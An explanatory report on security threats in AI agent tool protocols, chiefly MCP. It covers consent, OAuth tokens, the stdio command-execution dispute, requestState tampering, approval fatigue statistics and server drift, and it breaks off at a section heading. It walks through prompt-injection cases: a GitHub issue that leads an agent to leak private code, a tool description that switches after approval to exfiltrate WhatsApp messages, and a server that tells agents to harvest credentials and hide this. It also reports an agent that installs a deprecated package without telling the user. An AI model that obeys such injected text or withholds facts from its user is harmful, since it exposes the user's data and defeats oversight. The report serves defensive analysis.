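# Security threats in agent tool protocols: approval, credentials, server inconsistency and denial of service

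## How agents connect to tools and where security decisions are made

An agent tool protocol is a set of rules for how an AI agent (a language model that can take actions as well as write text) finds and uses external programs, such as file stores, mail accounts, databases and code repositories. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released as open source in November 2024. A developer who wants assistants to read a calendar writes one connector, called a server, in MCP's format, and any application that follows the format can use it. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's official software libraries nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Claude's directory offered over 950 servers (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

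An agent that uses tools acts for a person, often with that person's credentials and partly in response to text that person didn't write. The user's approval may not cover what the agent does later. A credential may reach the wrong server or stay valid after it is needed, and a server may behave differently from the one somebody checked. An attacker or a runaway loop may exhaust the server, the agent or the budget for both. Whether a defence can stop these failures depends on who makes each security decision and at what point in a request's path.

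### One request, from a sentence to an effect

Suppose a user types "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" into a chat assistant. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) distinguishes three pieces of software that handle the question. The host is the chat application, which runs the model and shows any approval prompts. The client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server. The server is the program that offers tools, here a weather service, and it can run in a data centre or on the user's own laptop.

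The client first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns a definition for each tool, containing a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) gives the example of a tool named `execute_sql`, which has a one-line description and a schema with two text arguments, a region and a database query. The host places these definitions in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next words. The context doesn't include the tool's code, so the model chooses a tool based on the definition that the server's author wrote.

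The model then reads the question, picks the weather tool and produces a structured request with "Lisbon" as an argument. The host may or may not ask the user for permission at this point. The client then sends the request to the server in a message, which is the tool call. The server runs its code, perhaps querying a forecasting service, and returns a result. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. One sentence from the user can set off many such rounds. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, gives the example of a travel assistant that starts from a prompt of a few words and works through airports, visa rules and flights to produce an itinerary.

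Several parties make choices along this path:

- The user, or an administrator, chooses which servers to connect.
- The model chooses the tool and its arguments, and it does so by prediction, without applying any rule that somebody wrote down.
- The host determines whether a person sees the call first.
- The server determines whether to accept the caller, and its code determines what actually happens.

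A tool's result needs as much scrutiny as the call to the tool, because the result enters the same context as the user's own words. If the tool fetches an email that contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it means an agent can misuse a tool that works exactly as its author intended.

### Two transports, one of which crosses a network

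A transport is the channel that carries messages between client and server. MCP defines two standard transports. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a message means the same thing on both, and only its framing and delivery differ. The difference in delivery matters a great deal for security.

In the first transport, stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine. The two exchange lines of text through standard input and standard output, the channels that an operating system gives every program. This exchange doesn't cross a network, so a company firewall can't inspect the tool call. The exchange also has no header layer, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) points out, so everything about a request is in the body of the message. A local server that manages a GitHub account still has to contact GitHub over the internet. The firewall may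 detect that second connection, but it uses GitHub's own interface and contains no MCP messages. A local server also runs with the user's rights on the machine unless somebody restricts it.

In the second transport, Streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent process that many clients can reach at one web address. The client sends each message as an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when it submits a form. The server answers with a single block of data or with a stream of progress updates that ends in the result. This is the transport that crosses a network, although the traffic stays on the machine if a developer runs the server on the same laptop as the client.

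A malicious website open in the user's browser can reach even a local server if the attacker re-points the site's domain name at the user's machine, a trick known as DNS rebinding. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires HTTP servers to check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request, and recommends that local servers listen only on localhost, the machine's internal address.

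### The same tool call before and after July 2026

Two dated revisions of the MCP specification matter in late 2026, those of 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026. When the newer one came out, the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, said most enterprises were running the older one. Both use JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a named function in another program by sending it a short structured text.

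Under the 2025-11-25 revision, a client that wants to call a tool over HTTP first performs a handshake. It sends an `initialize` request with its protocol version, name and capabilities, and the server's reply includes a session identifier. The client repeats that identifier on every later message. Leaving out the headers common to all web traffic, the weather call looks like this:

```
POST /mcp
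Mcp-Session-Id: 52b7-e01d

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon"}}}
```

A server can interpret the message only if it has stored the session state from the handshake. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, traces this design to MCP's original setting, where one desktop application talked to one local program. The design worked poorly for large services, because an operator running many copies of a server had to either route each client back to the copy that held its session or maintain a shared store of sessions.

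The 2026-07-28 revision removed both the handshake and the session, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* puts these at the head of its list of major changes. The same call is now complete in itself:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: forecast
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon"},
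  "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
            "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"}}}
```

Each request's `_meta` field carries the version and capabilities that were previously agreed in the handshake, so any copy of the server can answer. Two headers repeat the method and the tool's name, which lets a gateway route or refuse requests without reading the body. A server must reject a request whose headers and body disagree. Server developers can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers. In the `execute_sql` example, the region is copied into a header, but the query, which is the part that could do damage, appears only in the body.

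Tools often still need memory between calls; a shopping tool, for example, must add each item to the right basket. Under the new design, the server creates an identifier, called a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument on the next call.

Questions to the user work in a similar way. A tool may need an answer partway through a call, such as confirmation that it should delete three files. Servers could previously send such questions as requests of their own. Now the server returns the call unfinished with the question attached, and the client repeats the original call with the answer and any state that came with the question. This helps the user because, as Model Context Protocol noted when it published the release candidate, every such prompt now traces back to something the user or the agent started.

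The drawback is that the server's state now passes through a client that the server has no reason to trust before coming back. *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri) argues that this leaves server developers with a security responsibility. If handles are predictable, or a server fails to check the returned state for tampering, an attacker could take over another user's work. The paper adds that the specification warns about tampering but sets no standard method for preventing it. The paper makes a similar point about `_meta`, where a client can write anything, including a claim to be an administrator.

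The three work for Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, and they wrote before the final text appeared. The final text supports them on `_meta`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes client and server names as self-reported and unverified, and advises implementers not to rely on them for security decisions. The redesign removed protocol sessions, so attackers can no longer steal them. But a server would have much the same weakness if its author treated a handle as proof of identity.

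### Who signs in, and what a bearer token is

MCP uses OAuth when a server needs to identify the user behind a call. OAuth is the standard behind the web screens where users approve an app's access to their account. It has four roles. The user owns the data. The client, which in MCP is the MCP client, requests access to that data. The authorization server signs the user in, asks for consent and issues credentials. The resource server, which in MCP is the MCP server, holds the data or function and accepts those credentials.

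Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange step by step:

1. The client sends a request without a credential. The server refuses it, and the refusal tells the client where to look up the right authorization server.
2. The client opens a browser window at the authorization server, where the user signs in and agrees.
3. The browser brings back a short code, which the client trades for an access token, a string of characters.
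4. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the MCP server from then on.

The access token is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who presents it, without further proof of identity. Its scope lists the permissions the user granted, such as `files:read`. The server must check that the token was issued for that server and not for another service.

The user can therefore consent in two places, which are easy to confuse. The user agrees at the authorization server, typically once, that a client may read files. The host may later prompt the user about a particular call. The first consent produces a token that the server can check, but the message contains no record of the second.

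This authorization framework does not apply to stdio. Under the specification, stdio implementers should take credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a key in a configuration file. Authorization over HTTP is optional in the final specification, which only recommends its framework to implementers who support authorization. Zavodchik and colleagues wrote that the new revision forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1, and Jaiswal listed OAuth as a requirement, but both were describing the release candidate, and their claims are wrong for the final text. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication, though it gives no count.

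### What the protocol requires and what it leaves to others

Specifications like MCP's use "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for options. MCP's requirements mostly cover message format and token handling, and much of what a user would consider safety is left to others.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the specification provides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person approves a tool call | Host | A principle that hosts must obtain consent, and no means of checking that they did |
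| Whether callers must sign in | Server operator | An optional framework |
| Whether a token is valid for this server | Server | A required check, wherever the server uses the framework |
| How far to believe a tool's description | Host | A warning to distrust it unless the server is trusted |
| What the tool's code does | Server's author | A warning that tools amount to arbitrary code execution |
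| How to protect state between calls | Server's author | A rule that such state needs an explicit identifier, and a warning about tampering |

On the first row, the 2025 specification states that users must understand and explicitly consent to all operations, but also that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It says implementers should build the consent screens and access controls. The July 2026 draft from Model Context Protocol repeats the consent principles.

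The concession follows from what a message can contain. A `tools/call` request has fields for the tool's name and arguments, but no standard field for evidence that a person approved the call. Adding one would achieve little, because the host would fill it in and the server would have no independent way to verify it. The client likewise receives the tool's definition and result, but cannot observe what the code does in between.

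Other agent protocols have the same limits. Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another, and its Agent Payments Protocol lets an agent buy things for a user. Like MCP, both use a description of what the other side offers, structured messages, credentials and some form of consent.

### The NSA's information sheet

The National Security Agency published its sheet in May 2026 for readers including operators of US national security systems and defence contractors. The sheet is non-binding guidance based on published research and disclosed flaws, not on the agency's own measurements. It lists eight concerns: weak access control, insecure serialization (converting structured data into text and back), poor approval workflows, weak token or session security, misconfiguration and poor implementation, inconsistent behaviour, poor or missing audit logs, and denial of service.

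All of the sheet's dated links to the specification lead to the 2025-11-25 revision, so parts of the sheet are out of date. It warns about stolen session identifiers, but the July revision removed these from the protocol. It also describes MCP as reversing the usual pattern by having servers query clients, but under the July revision a server can only include its questions in a response to a client. The concerns about approval and optional authorization still apply, as does most of the warning about bearer tokens, which still work for anyone who obtains one. The passages on sessions also still apply to organisations that have not yet moved to the July revision.

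## What a user's approval covers

A server that receives a tool call can't determine whether a person agreed to it, so what the person agreed to beforehand matters a great deal. "Approval" can mean letting a server connect, granting access to an account, or confirming a single call. A developer who wants a coding assistant to work with GitHub, the code-hosting service, may do all three within a few minutes.

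### Connecting a server, granting access, confirming a call

The developer starts by adding a GitHub server to the assistant. If the server runs on the developer's machine, this means agreeing to run a program there. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that a client offering one-click set-up of local servers must show the exact command in full, including its arguments, identify it as a potentially dangerous operation that runs code, and wait for explicit approval. The client should also highlight risky patterns, such as commands that delete files, and warn that the server will have the same privileges as the client. The lasting record of this consent is typically a configuration file entry containing the command and its arguments. From then on, the host can start the program, and the server's tool definitions can enter the model's context.

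The server then needs access to the developer's GitHub account, and a consent page opens in the browser. When an MCP server connects clients to another company's service, the Model Context Protocol requires the server's consent page to name the requesting client, list the permissions it wants and show the address that will receive the credentials. The server must also record which clients each user has approved. Recording only that a user has consented is dangerous, because an attacker can register a new client and send the user a link, and a cookie left from an earlier, genuine consent may lead the other company's authorization server to skip its consent screen. Once access is granted, whoever holds the token can use every permission in it until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

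Confirmation of a single call comes last. The host displays what the agent proposes to do, and the user allows or refuses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, originally required the user's approval for every file write and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), a default described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Whether the answer is recorded depends on the host, and the NSA observes that some implementations don't support codifying such approvals at all. Approval covers only the displayed call unless the user chooses an "always allow" option, which also permits later calls that nobody has seen yet.

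### "The user approved it, so it is authorized"

When an agent does damage, somebody can usually point to a click. The argument from that click to the conclusion that the action was authorized needs four premises:

1. The prompt described the action truly.
2. The person understood the description.
3. The decision was the person's own.
4. The action carried out was the one described.

Each of them has failed in a documented case or demonstration.

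An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit the fact that matters. Glow Labs, the research team of a security company, read transcripts of real sessions with AI coding agents and found agents installing abandoned MCP servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that when a developer asked for "a GitHub MCP" without naming a package, the agent chose an archived server over the one GitHub maintains. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user. The rule about showing the exact command would not have helped that user, because the command would have included the package's name but no sign that security fixes had stopped.

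Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which a deprecated server turned up. In 98% of them the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. Because of how the sessions were selected, these percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents choose deprecated servers. Glow Labs also counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, although a download count includes automated installs and repeat installs by the same person.

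Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how a stranger could obtain private code through GitHub's official MCP server. In the demonstration, a user has a public repository and a private one, and works on them through Claude Desktop. The attacker files an issue (a public bug report or request) in the public repository and includes instructions for the agent. When the agent reads the issue while working, it follows the instructions and leaks data from the private repository. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the demonstration used no bug in the server. The agent could reach the private repository because it was working through the user's account.

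The NSA blames how much access the user grants. A user who connects this server gives its tools blanket access, which may include reading and writing across all public and private repositories, so the tools can copy private content into a public place. In its sheet, the agency refers to "malicious or compromised tools", which doesn't fit Invariant Labs' demonstration very well. In that demonstration, GitHub's own tool worked as designed, and only the text of the issue was malicious.

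A user in this position probably understood that the assistant could act on the account, but the approval also gave anyone able to file an issue in the public repository a chance to direct that access. This risk would be hard to explain on a consent screen because it comes from combining a broad grant, a public issue tracker and a model that reads instructions and data in the same context.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking and approving the agent's actions, but that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". Even a user who checks every call has to notice that reading a private repository has nothing to do with a task about public issues. If the agent's access had been limited to the public repository, it could not have read the private one, whether or not the user noticed the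 call.

### The dispute over stdio servers

A public argument began in April 2026 over whether the decision was the user's own. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* examined how MCP's official software libraries start a local server. The application passes the library a command with its arguments, and the library runs it. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the library returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security, which sells tools for securing software, called this "an architectural design decision" rather than a coding error, and argued that every developer who builds on the libraries inherits the exposure.

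Anthropic disputed this, and ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes its reply that the behaviour is not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". The file is the configuration in which the host lists its servers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own competing product, also quotes Anthropic as saying that the design represents "a secure default", and quotes similar answers from other vendors. The makers of Cursor, a coding editor, replied that the user must click to accept an edit to the file.

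Anthropic's position assumes that the person who approves the change owns or controls the machine, can see what will change, and is free to refuse. The position is strong when all three are true. The stdio transport exists to start programs, and a malicious program can do damage however carefully the library inspected the command beforehand. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* likewise states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the transport is not a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach).

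But several of OX Security's cases don't meet those assumptions. OX Security found more than 915 copies of LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, reachable from the internet. Anyone could get a session token from one of these copies without logging in, submit a stdio configuration and run a command on the operator's machine, and the operator received no prompt. At Letta AI, a platform for building agents, the web page offered only remote connection types, but the software behind it also accepted stdio. The researchers altered an outgoing request and ran commands on the company's production servers.

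The Windsurf case is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's reply, because here the user is at the machine. Windsurf is a coding editor whose agent can write to the MCP configuration file. The researchers lured a user to a website that fed the agent a hidden instruction. According to OX Security, Windsurf then modified the file without showing the user what would change, and the new entry's command ran at once. OX Security lists five coding tools as vulnerable and says only Windsurf could be attacked without user interaction, though elsewhere on the same page it also lists Cursor under "zero-click" attacks. "Explicit user permission" seems to fit Cursor's design as its makers describe it, but it doesn't fit Windsurf, or LangFlow, where the attacker would have been the one giving permission.

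OX Security's own view of consent is that it can't bear this much weight. Its researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers", and that one cannot expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same problem separately. They wanted the libraries to limit what a yes can authorize. flyingpenguin lists the four changes they proposed:

- replace free-form commands with a declared manifest;
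- block high-risk programs by default;
- require developers to set a "dangerous mode" flag before a configuration can use dynamic arguments;
- have marketplaces verify who wrote a server.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol.

One of OX Security's own cases shows a weakness in the simpler forms of this remedy. Flowise, another agent-building tool, already permitted only certain commands and stripped out special characters, but the researchers bypassed these checks in a single step by using an option of a permitted program to run something else. They reasonably present this as evidence that filtering in each application is inadequate, but a list of permitted program names in the official library would have the same weakness. The list would also have to specify the exact arguments, as in OX Security's proposal that users choose only from complete, preconfigured commands. Being listed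 in a registry does not guarantee that a server is benign either, since 9 of the 11 registries that the researchers tried accepted their trial malicious server.

The commands that the researchers ran on six live platforms are much better evidence that the problem is real than the headline numbers are. The figure of over 150 million counts downloads rather than exposed machines, and 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* also quotes an outside academic, Kevin Curran of Ulster University, who sided with the researchers and called the gap "shocking".

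Anthropic is right that agreeing to run a local server means agreeing to run code, and no check in a library will change that. But its reply doesn't address cases where no one with authority over the machine saw a prompt. For those, the "dangerous mode" flag seems the most worthwhile of the four proposals. It wouldn't stop any attack by itself, but it would require developers to state in the code that outsiders may supply commands, and some would then decide against allowing it. ITPro reports that Anthropic later revised its security policy to recommend caution with stdio adapters, but left developers responsible for securing the code.

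### Permission to browse the web

An agent may do something the user didn't approve even when the prompt was accurate and the user understood it and answered freely. One of the abandoned servers in Glow Labs' research connects an agent to Puppeteer, a program for controlling a web browser. Glow Labs found that a prompt injection could lead the agent to start any process on the machine instead of the browser, allowing an attacker to run any command. Help Net Security explains that the host doesn't stop the call because the developer has already agreed to let the agent browse.

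The permission applied to the tool, whose code could do far more than its description suggested. The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow Labs had seen no exploitation. An approval can also end up covering more than the user expected when a server gains new abilities later, but the Puppeteer problem required no change to the server.

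A user's approval can be limited to a single action only if it is tied to that action and the software that acts on the approval checks the tie. MCP's July 2026 revision includes a mechanism that server developers can use to do this.

### "Delete 3 files?"

When Model Context Protocol published the release candidate for that revision, it illustrated mid-call questions with a tool that asks "Delete 3 files?". When the client repeats the call with the user's answer, it also returns a string called `requestState`, which the server sent along with the question. The server keeps nothing in memory while it waits, so the string must contain whatever it needs to resume. In the example the string looks like gibberish, but it is only base64, a common way of writing data in plain characters that anyone can reverse. It decodes to this:

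```
{"step": 1, "files": ["a", "b", "c"]}
```

If the server trusts the string it gets back, a dishonest client can decode it, change the step to 2, replace the three files with a different one, and encode it again. The server then resumes at step 2, assumes the user has already consented, and deletes a file the user was never asked about. Körbächer (2026) works through this case in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, with a system file as the new target.

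Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the string a client returns as input from an attacker. If the string affects authorization, access to resources or the logic of the operation, the server must protect its integrity and reject any string that fails the check. The final text lists two suitable techniques but leaves the format to the developer.

The simpler technique is HMAC, a method for computing a short code from a message and a secret key. The server uses its key *k* to compute *t* = HMAC(*k*, *s*) for the state *s*, then sends *s* and *t* together. When a state *s′* comes back with a code *t′*, the server computes HMAC(*k*, *s′*) and continues only if the result equals *t′*. A client without *k* can change the list of files but can't produce the matching code. The other technique, authenticated encryption, gives the same protection and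 also prevents the client from reading the state. With either technique, every copy of the server that might receive the repeated call needs the key.

An unaltered state can still turn up in the wrong place. Model Context Protocol recommends putting three more things inside the protected string, and a server that followed the advice might issue something like this to a user named Maria:

```
{"step": 1, "op": "delete", "files": ["a", "b", "c"],
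 "user": "maria",
 "expires": "14:05",
 "request": "digest of: delete_files, folder=drafts"}
```

Without the user's identity, anyone else who obtained the string could resume Maria's deletion as their own. The server must compare the name in the string with the identity it has just authenticated, not with a name the client supplies. Without the expiry time, an approval given today would still work next month, when *a*, *b* and *c* might contain different things. The last field holds a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the method and the important arguments of the original call. Without it, a client could take a state issued for the drafts folder and attach it to a call about the contracts folder, which may also contain a file called *a*.

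Even then, the same client can send the same valid string twice before 14:05. If Maria creates a new file called *a* at 14:02, a second submission could delete that file too. Model Context Protocol warns that binding the string to a user, expiry time and request doesn't guarantee single use, and requires servers to enforce single use themselves wherever it matters. Körbächer recommends a one-time identifier for destructive operations, which means the server must store a little data after all. The state above ties Maria's approval to file names. To tie it to the contents she had in mind, the server would also have to include a fingerprint of each file.

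Protecting the state doesn't prove that Maria clicked anything, because the client also writes the answer, and a dishonest client can write "yes". If that client already holds Maria's credentials, it may be able to delete her files directly. The protection matters most when the server checks something at step 1, such as whether Maria is allowed to delete these files, and relies on that check at step 2. If the client could edit the state in between, it could delete files that Maria herself isn't allowed to delete.

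It also doesn't protect Maria from the server. The server writes both the question and the state, and the specification forbids the client to parse the state, so the host can't compare the two. "Delete 3 files?" could refer to any three files. Listing the file names in the question would give her something to check and would take the developer almost no effort.

Some clients can't ask the user questions, and a server must not send questions to those clients. Körbächer advises that a destructive operation that needs confirmation should then end in a clean refusal rather than an unsafe fallback.

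### How carefully people read prompts

These mechanisms ensure that a user's approval applies to the right action. Their value depends on how much thought the user gave to that approval, and the measurements from 2026 are discouraging.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic had earlier reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argued that many of these approvals are not meaningful reviews. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

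A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive. If 1 command in 50 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, someone has to show them dangerous commands and count how many they reject.

Anthropic did a test of this kind. In the account by Hyrax, a software company's blog, human testers and an automated classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous) dealt with the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

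| | Human testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Dangerous commands let through | 910 | 116 |
| Block rate early in a session | about 17% | flat throughout |
| Block rate after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | flat throughout |

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands near the start of a session, before 50 prompts had tired them. Perhaps they didn't recognise the commands as dangerous, or assumed that a coding tool would propose sensible ones. Either way, a shorter session would have helped them only a little.

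There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Anthropic ran the test and published it in support of a change to its own product. The sample is 1,053 commands, not people, and answers from one tester are likely to resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger than the count suggests. A tester may also be less careful than a developer whose own files are at stake. The gap between 14% and 89% is large enough, though, that the result probably holds despite these doubts for the kind of command in the test. It may not hold for people who approve emails or calendar changes, because both the test and the approval rates concern one coding tool.

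However, Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which outline what the agent intends to do before it starts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but people also reject plans because they dislike the approach, and a developer who rejects a plan for its poor design might still miss a dangerous step in a well-designed one. The comparison does suggest that people use their judgement more when asked about something they have an opinion on.

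### What to do instead of asking every time

Asking about every action also prevents users from starting a large task and walking away, according to Anthropic, which calls it a safe default. Given the block rates above, it is less safe than that description implies.

Claude Code lets users turn off approval prompts entirely with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Choosing "always allow" for a single tool is less drastic, but the GitHub and Puppeteer cases show how much that can permit.

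Risk-based prompting is meant to ask users only the questions that matter. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action before it runs and stops those it classifies as dangerous. Hyrax notes that Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, while enterprise customers and API users still have to opt in. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that adopters on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. That difference may not be due to auto mode, because teams that adopt a new mode early may well have been busier already.

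On the evidence so far, the classifier is clearly better than a person at reviewing dangerous shell commands. It still let through 116 of the 1,053, and its block rate on a fixed set of commands is not a reliable measure of how well it would stop an attacker who can keep testing commands until one gets through. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This is sensible when the classifier is overcautious, but in a real attack it would leave the decision to a person, who is much less likely to stop the attack, according to Anthropic's figures.

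A server can do some of this sorting too, and it may have better information than the host. Model Context Protocol's announcement of the July revision quotes Supabase, a database company, which plans to have its tools confirm the cost of a new project before creating it and ask again before running a query that would delete data. The server's code can work out what the query would delete, while a host may have only a tool name and a block of text. This works only if the server is honest. A server may also repeat its question when it doesn't get the answer it needs, and a tired user may eventually give in.

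Sandboxing limits what an approved program can reach. The Model Context Protocol recommends it for local servers, with minimal access to files and the network by default and a way for users to grant more. A sandbox would have contained much of the damage from the Puppeteer flaw or a malicious stdio command, whatever the user had approved. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. It would have done very little in the GitHub case, which called for narrower permissions because the agent used valid credentials to read and write through GitHub's own interface.

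The right measure depends on where the harm would occur. For a program on the user's own machine, a sandbox protects better than any number of approval prompts. For an account, the permissions in the grant matter most, because they apply even when nobody is paying attention. Prompts are best saved for expensive or irreversible actions, and each should name what the action would affect and limit the approval to that. There is still some value in asking more often than a classifier would, because a person can stop an agent from tidying up the wrong folder. That command is ordinary but not what the user wanted, and a test built from dangerous commands doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen.

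## Servers that change after they have been approved

A person who approves a server can judge only its current version, and the program behind the approved name may be different a week later. Drift is any change to a server's tool definitions, code or dependencies after approval. Most drift is ordinary maintenance, such as bug fixes, new tools and library updates. But an attacker can make harmful changes in the same way, and many hosts would keep using the server as before in either case.

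### Four changes behind one name

Suppose a company connects its assistant to a server called `team-mail`, which reads and sends email. The name can stay the same while any of these changes:

- The tool definition. The server returns a new description or schema the next time the client asks for its tools, and the model reads the new text.
- The server's code. A new release does something else with each message, possibly under the old description.
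- The dependencies. These are libraries by other authors that the server's code relies on, and a new version of one can arrive without a new release of the server.
- The content that the tools return. Tomorrow's inbox holds different messages, and one of them may contain an injected instruction.

A mail tool is supposed to return new messages over time, so a change in the content a server returns isn't drift. Such changes still matter for approval because no check of the server can predict what future messages will contain.

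Attackers have already made harmful changes through both code and dependencies. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the postmark-mcp package shipped fifteen clean versions before a new one added a single line of code that sent data out. Fogel's *Deadbugz* (2026) describes the package as a counterfeit and the stolen data as copies of outgoing email. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a library many agent frameworks use to reach language models, was on the public Python Package Index for three hours. It was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Developers who had not chosen LiteLLM could still have received the backdoor because another package depended on it.

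The approval remains in force after all four changes because the host typically records only the server's name and its command or address. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that trust rests on a server's address or its path on disk, and that the protocol requires no check on the content behind it. Encryption doesn't provide that check. A certificate shows that the client reached the right address, and it remains valid after the operator installs new code there. The user's access token also keeps working. The NSA observes that a connected server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval, and that users often don't learn of such changes, whether malicious or well meant.

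### The trivia tool and the WhatsApp messages

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the danger of a tool definition that changes after installation. In the demonstration, the user had connected a trusted WhatsApp server and an untrusted server. According to Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, the untrusted server advertised a tool named `get_fact_of_the_day`, which looked harmless when the user installed it.

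The NSA explains that the server switched to a malicious description after its second use. The new description made the agent use the WhatsApp tools to send the user's message history to the attacker, disguised as an ordinary message. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because the agent read the messages through the user's own connection. The WhatsApp server didn't have to change either, because the model reads the definitions from every connected server in one context, so the trivia tool's description could redirect the agent's use of a different tool.

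A user who carefully read the trivia tool's description at installation would have been right to consider it harmless, because the server changed the description only after the client had approved it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* calls this a rug pull.

Somebody tried the same technique outside a laboratory in August 2026. Fogel reports on a server called productivity-suite, which offered one tool to format text and one to summarise it. The server counted each client's tool calls and after the third returned new tool descriptions, so a quick test with one or two calls would have found nothing wrong. The new descriptions contained instructions for the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. A single GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes, most of which would have added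 the server to a project's configuration. When Fogel checked, maintainers had merged none of them through GitHub's normal mechanism; 19 were closed and four were still open.

The productivity suite's public source code contained the malicious text and the three-call trigger from the start and never changed. Only the definitions that clients received changed later. Inspecting the code before approval could therefore have caught this attack, whereas inspecting postmark-mcp's early versions would have found nothing malicious.

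### Drift in the public registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how common drift is, using a copy of the whole public MCP registry, where developers publish servers under fixed names. The copy was made in August 2026 and contains 21,643 servers, with versions going back to September 2025. Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one version and so could show a change. Kraishan compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions on three fields: the description, the packages to install and the web addresses to contact.

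| What changed between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any of the three fields | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Web address added | 10.4% |
| Web address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. Kraishan calls a change silent if every identifier stays the same while the meaning or the destination changes. Every rewritten description counts as silent by this rule, even if the developer only corrected a typo, so 40.6% is a poor measure of danger. The description also summarizes the server as a whole, and registry records contain no tool definitions, so the census couldn't have detected switches like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration or measured how often they happen.

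The 370 servers that moved to a different host are the most relevant to security, because a takeover would look the same in the registry. Kraishan doesn't claim that any were attacks and expects most to be routine moves. A host application that had copied the old address into its configuration would keep contacting that address, so the move matters to new users and to any host application that looks the name up again.

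Kraishan gives no false-positive rate for drift. The paper reports that 129 of 294 findings were false alarms on manual review, but those findings came from a separate scanner that searched source code for security flaws. Checking whether two text fields differ leaves little room for error. Deciding which differences are harmful is harder, and Kraishan didn't attempt it in the census, so the census provides no estimate of how much drift is malicious.

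Of the servers that changed, half first did so within a day. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation would typically describe a server that had already changed. But the early changes may well be developers correcting a new listing, which wouldn't affect somebody who installs the server months later. Servers with silent drift also had about three times the odds of a serious finding from the code scanner. Kraishan suggests that immature development practices explain both. Code size might also explain part of the link, because larger projects had many more findings and this comparison didn't adjust for size.

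### One fixed version, fifteen sets of dependencies

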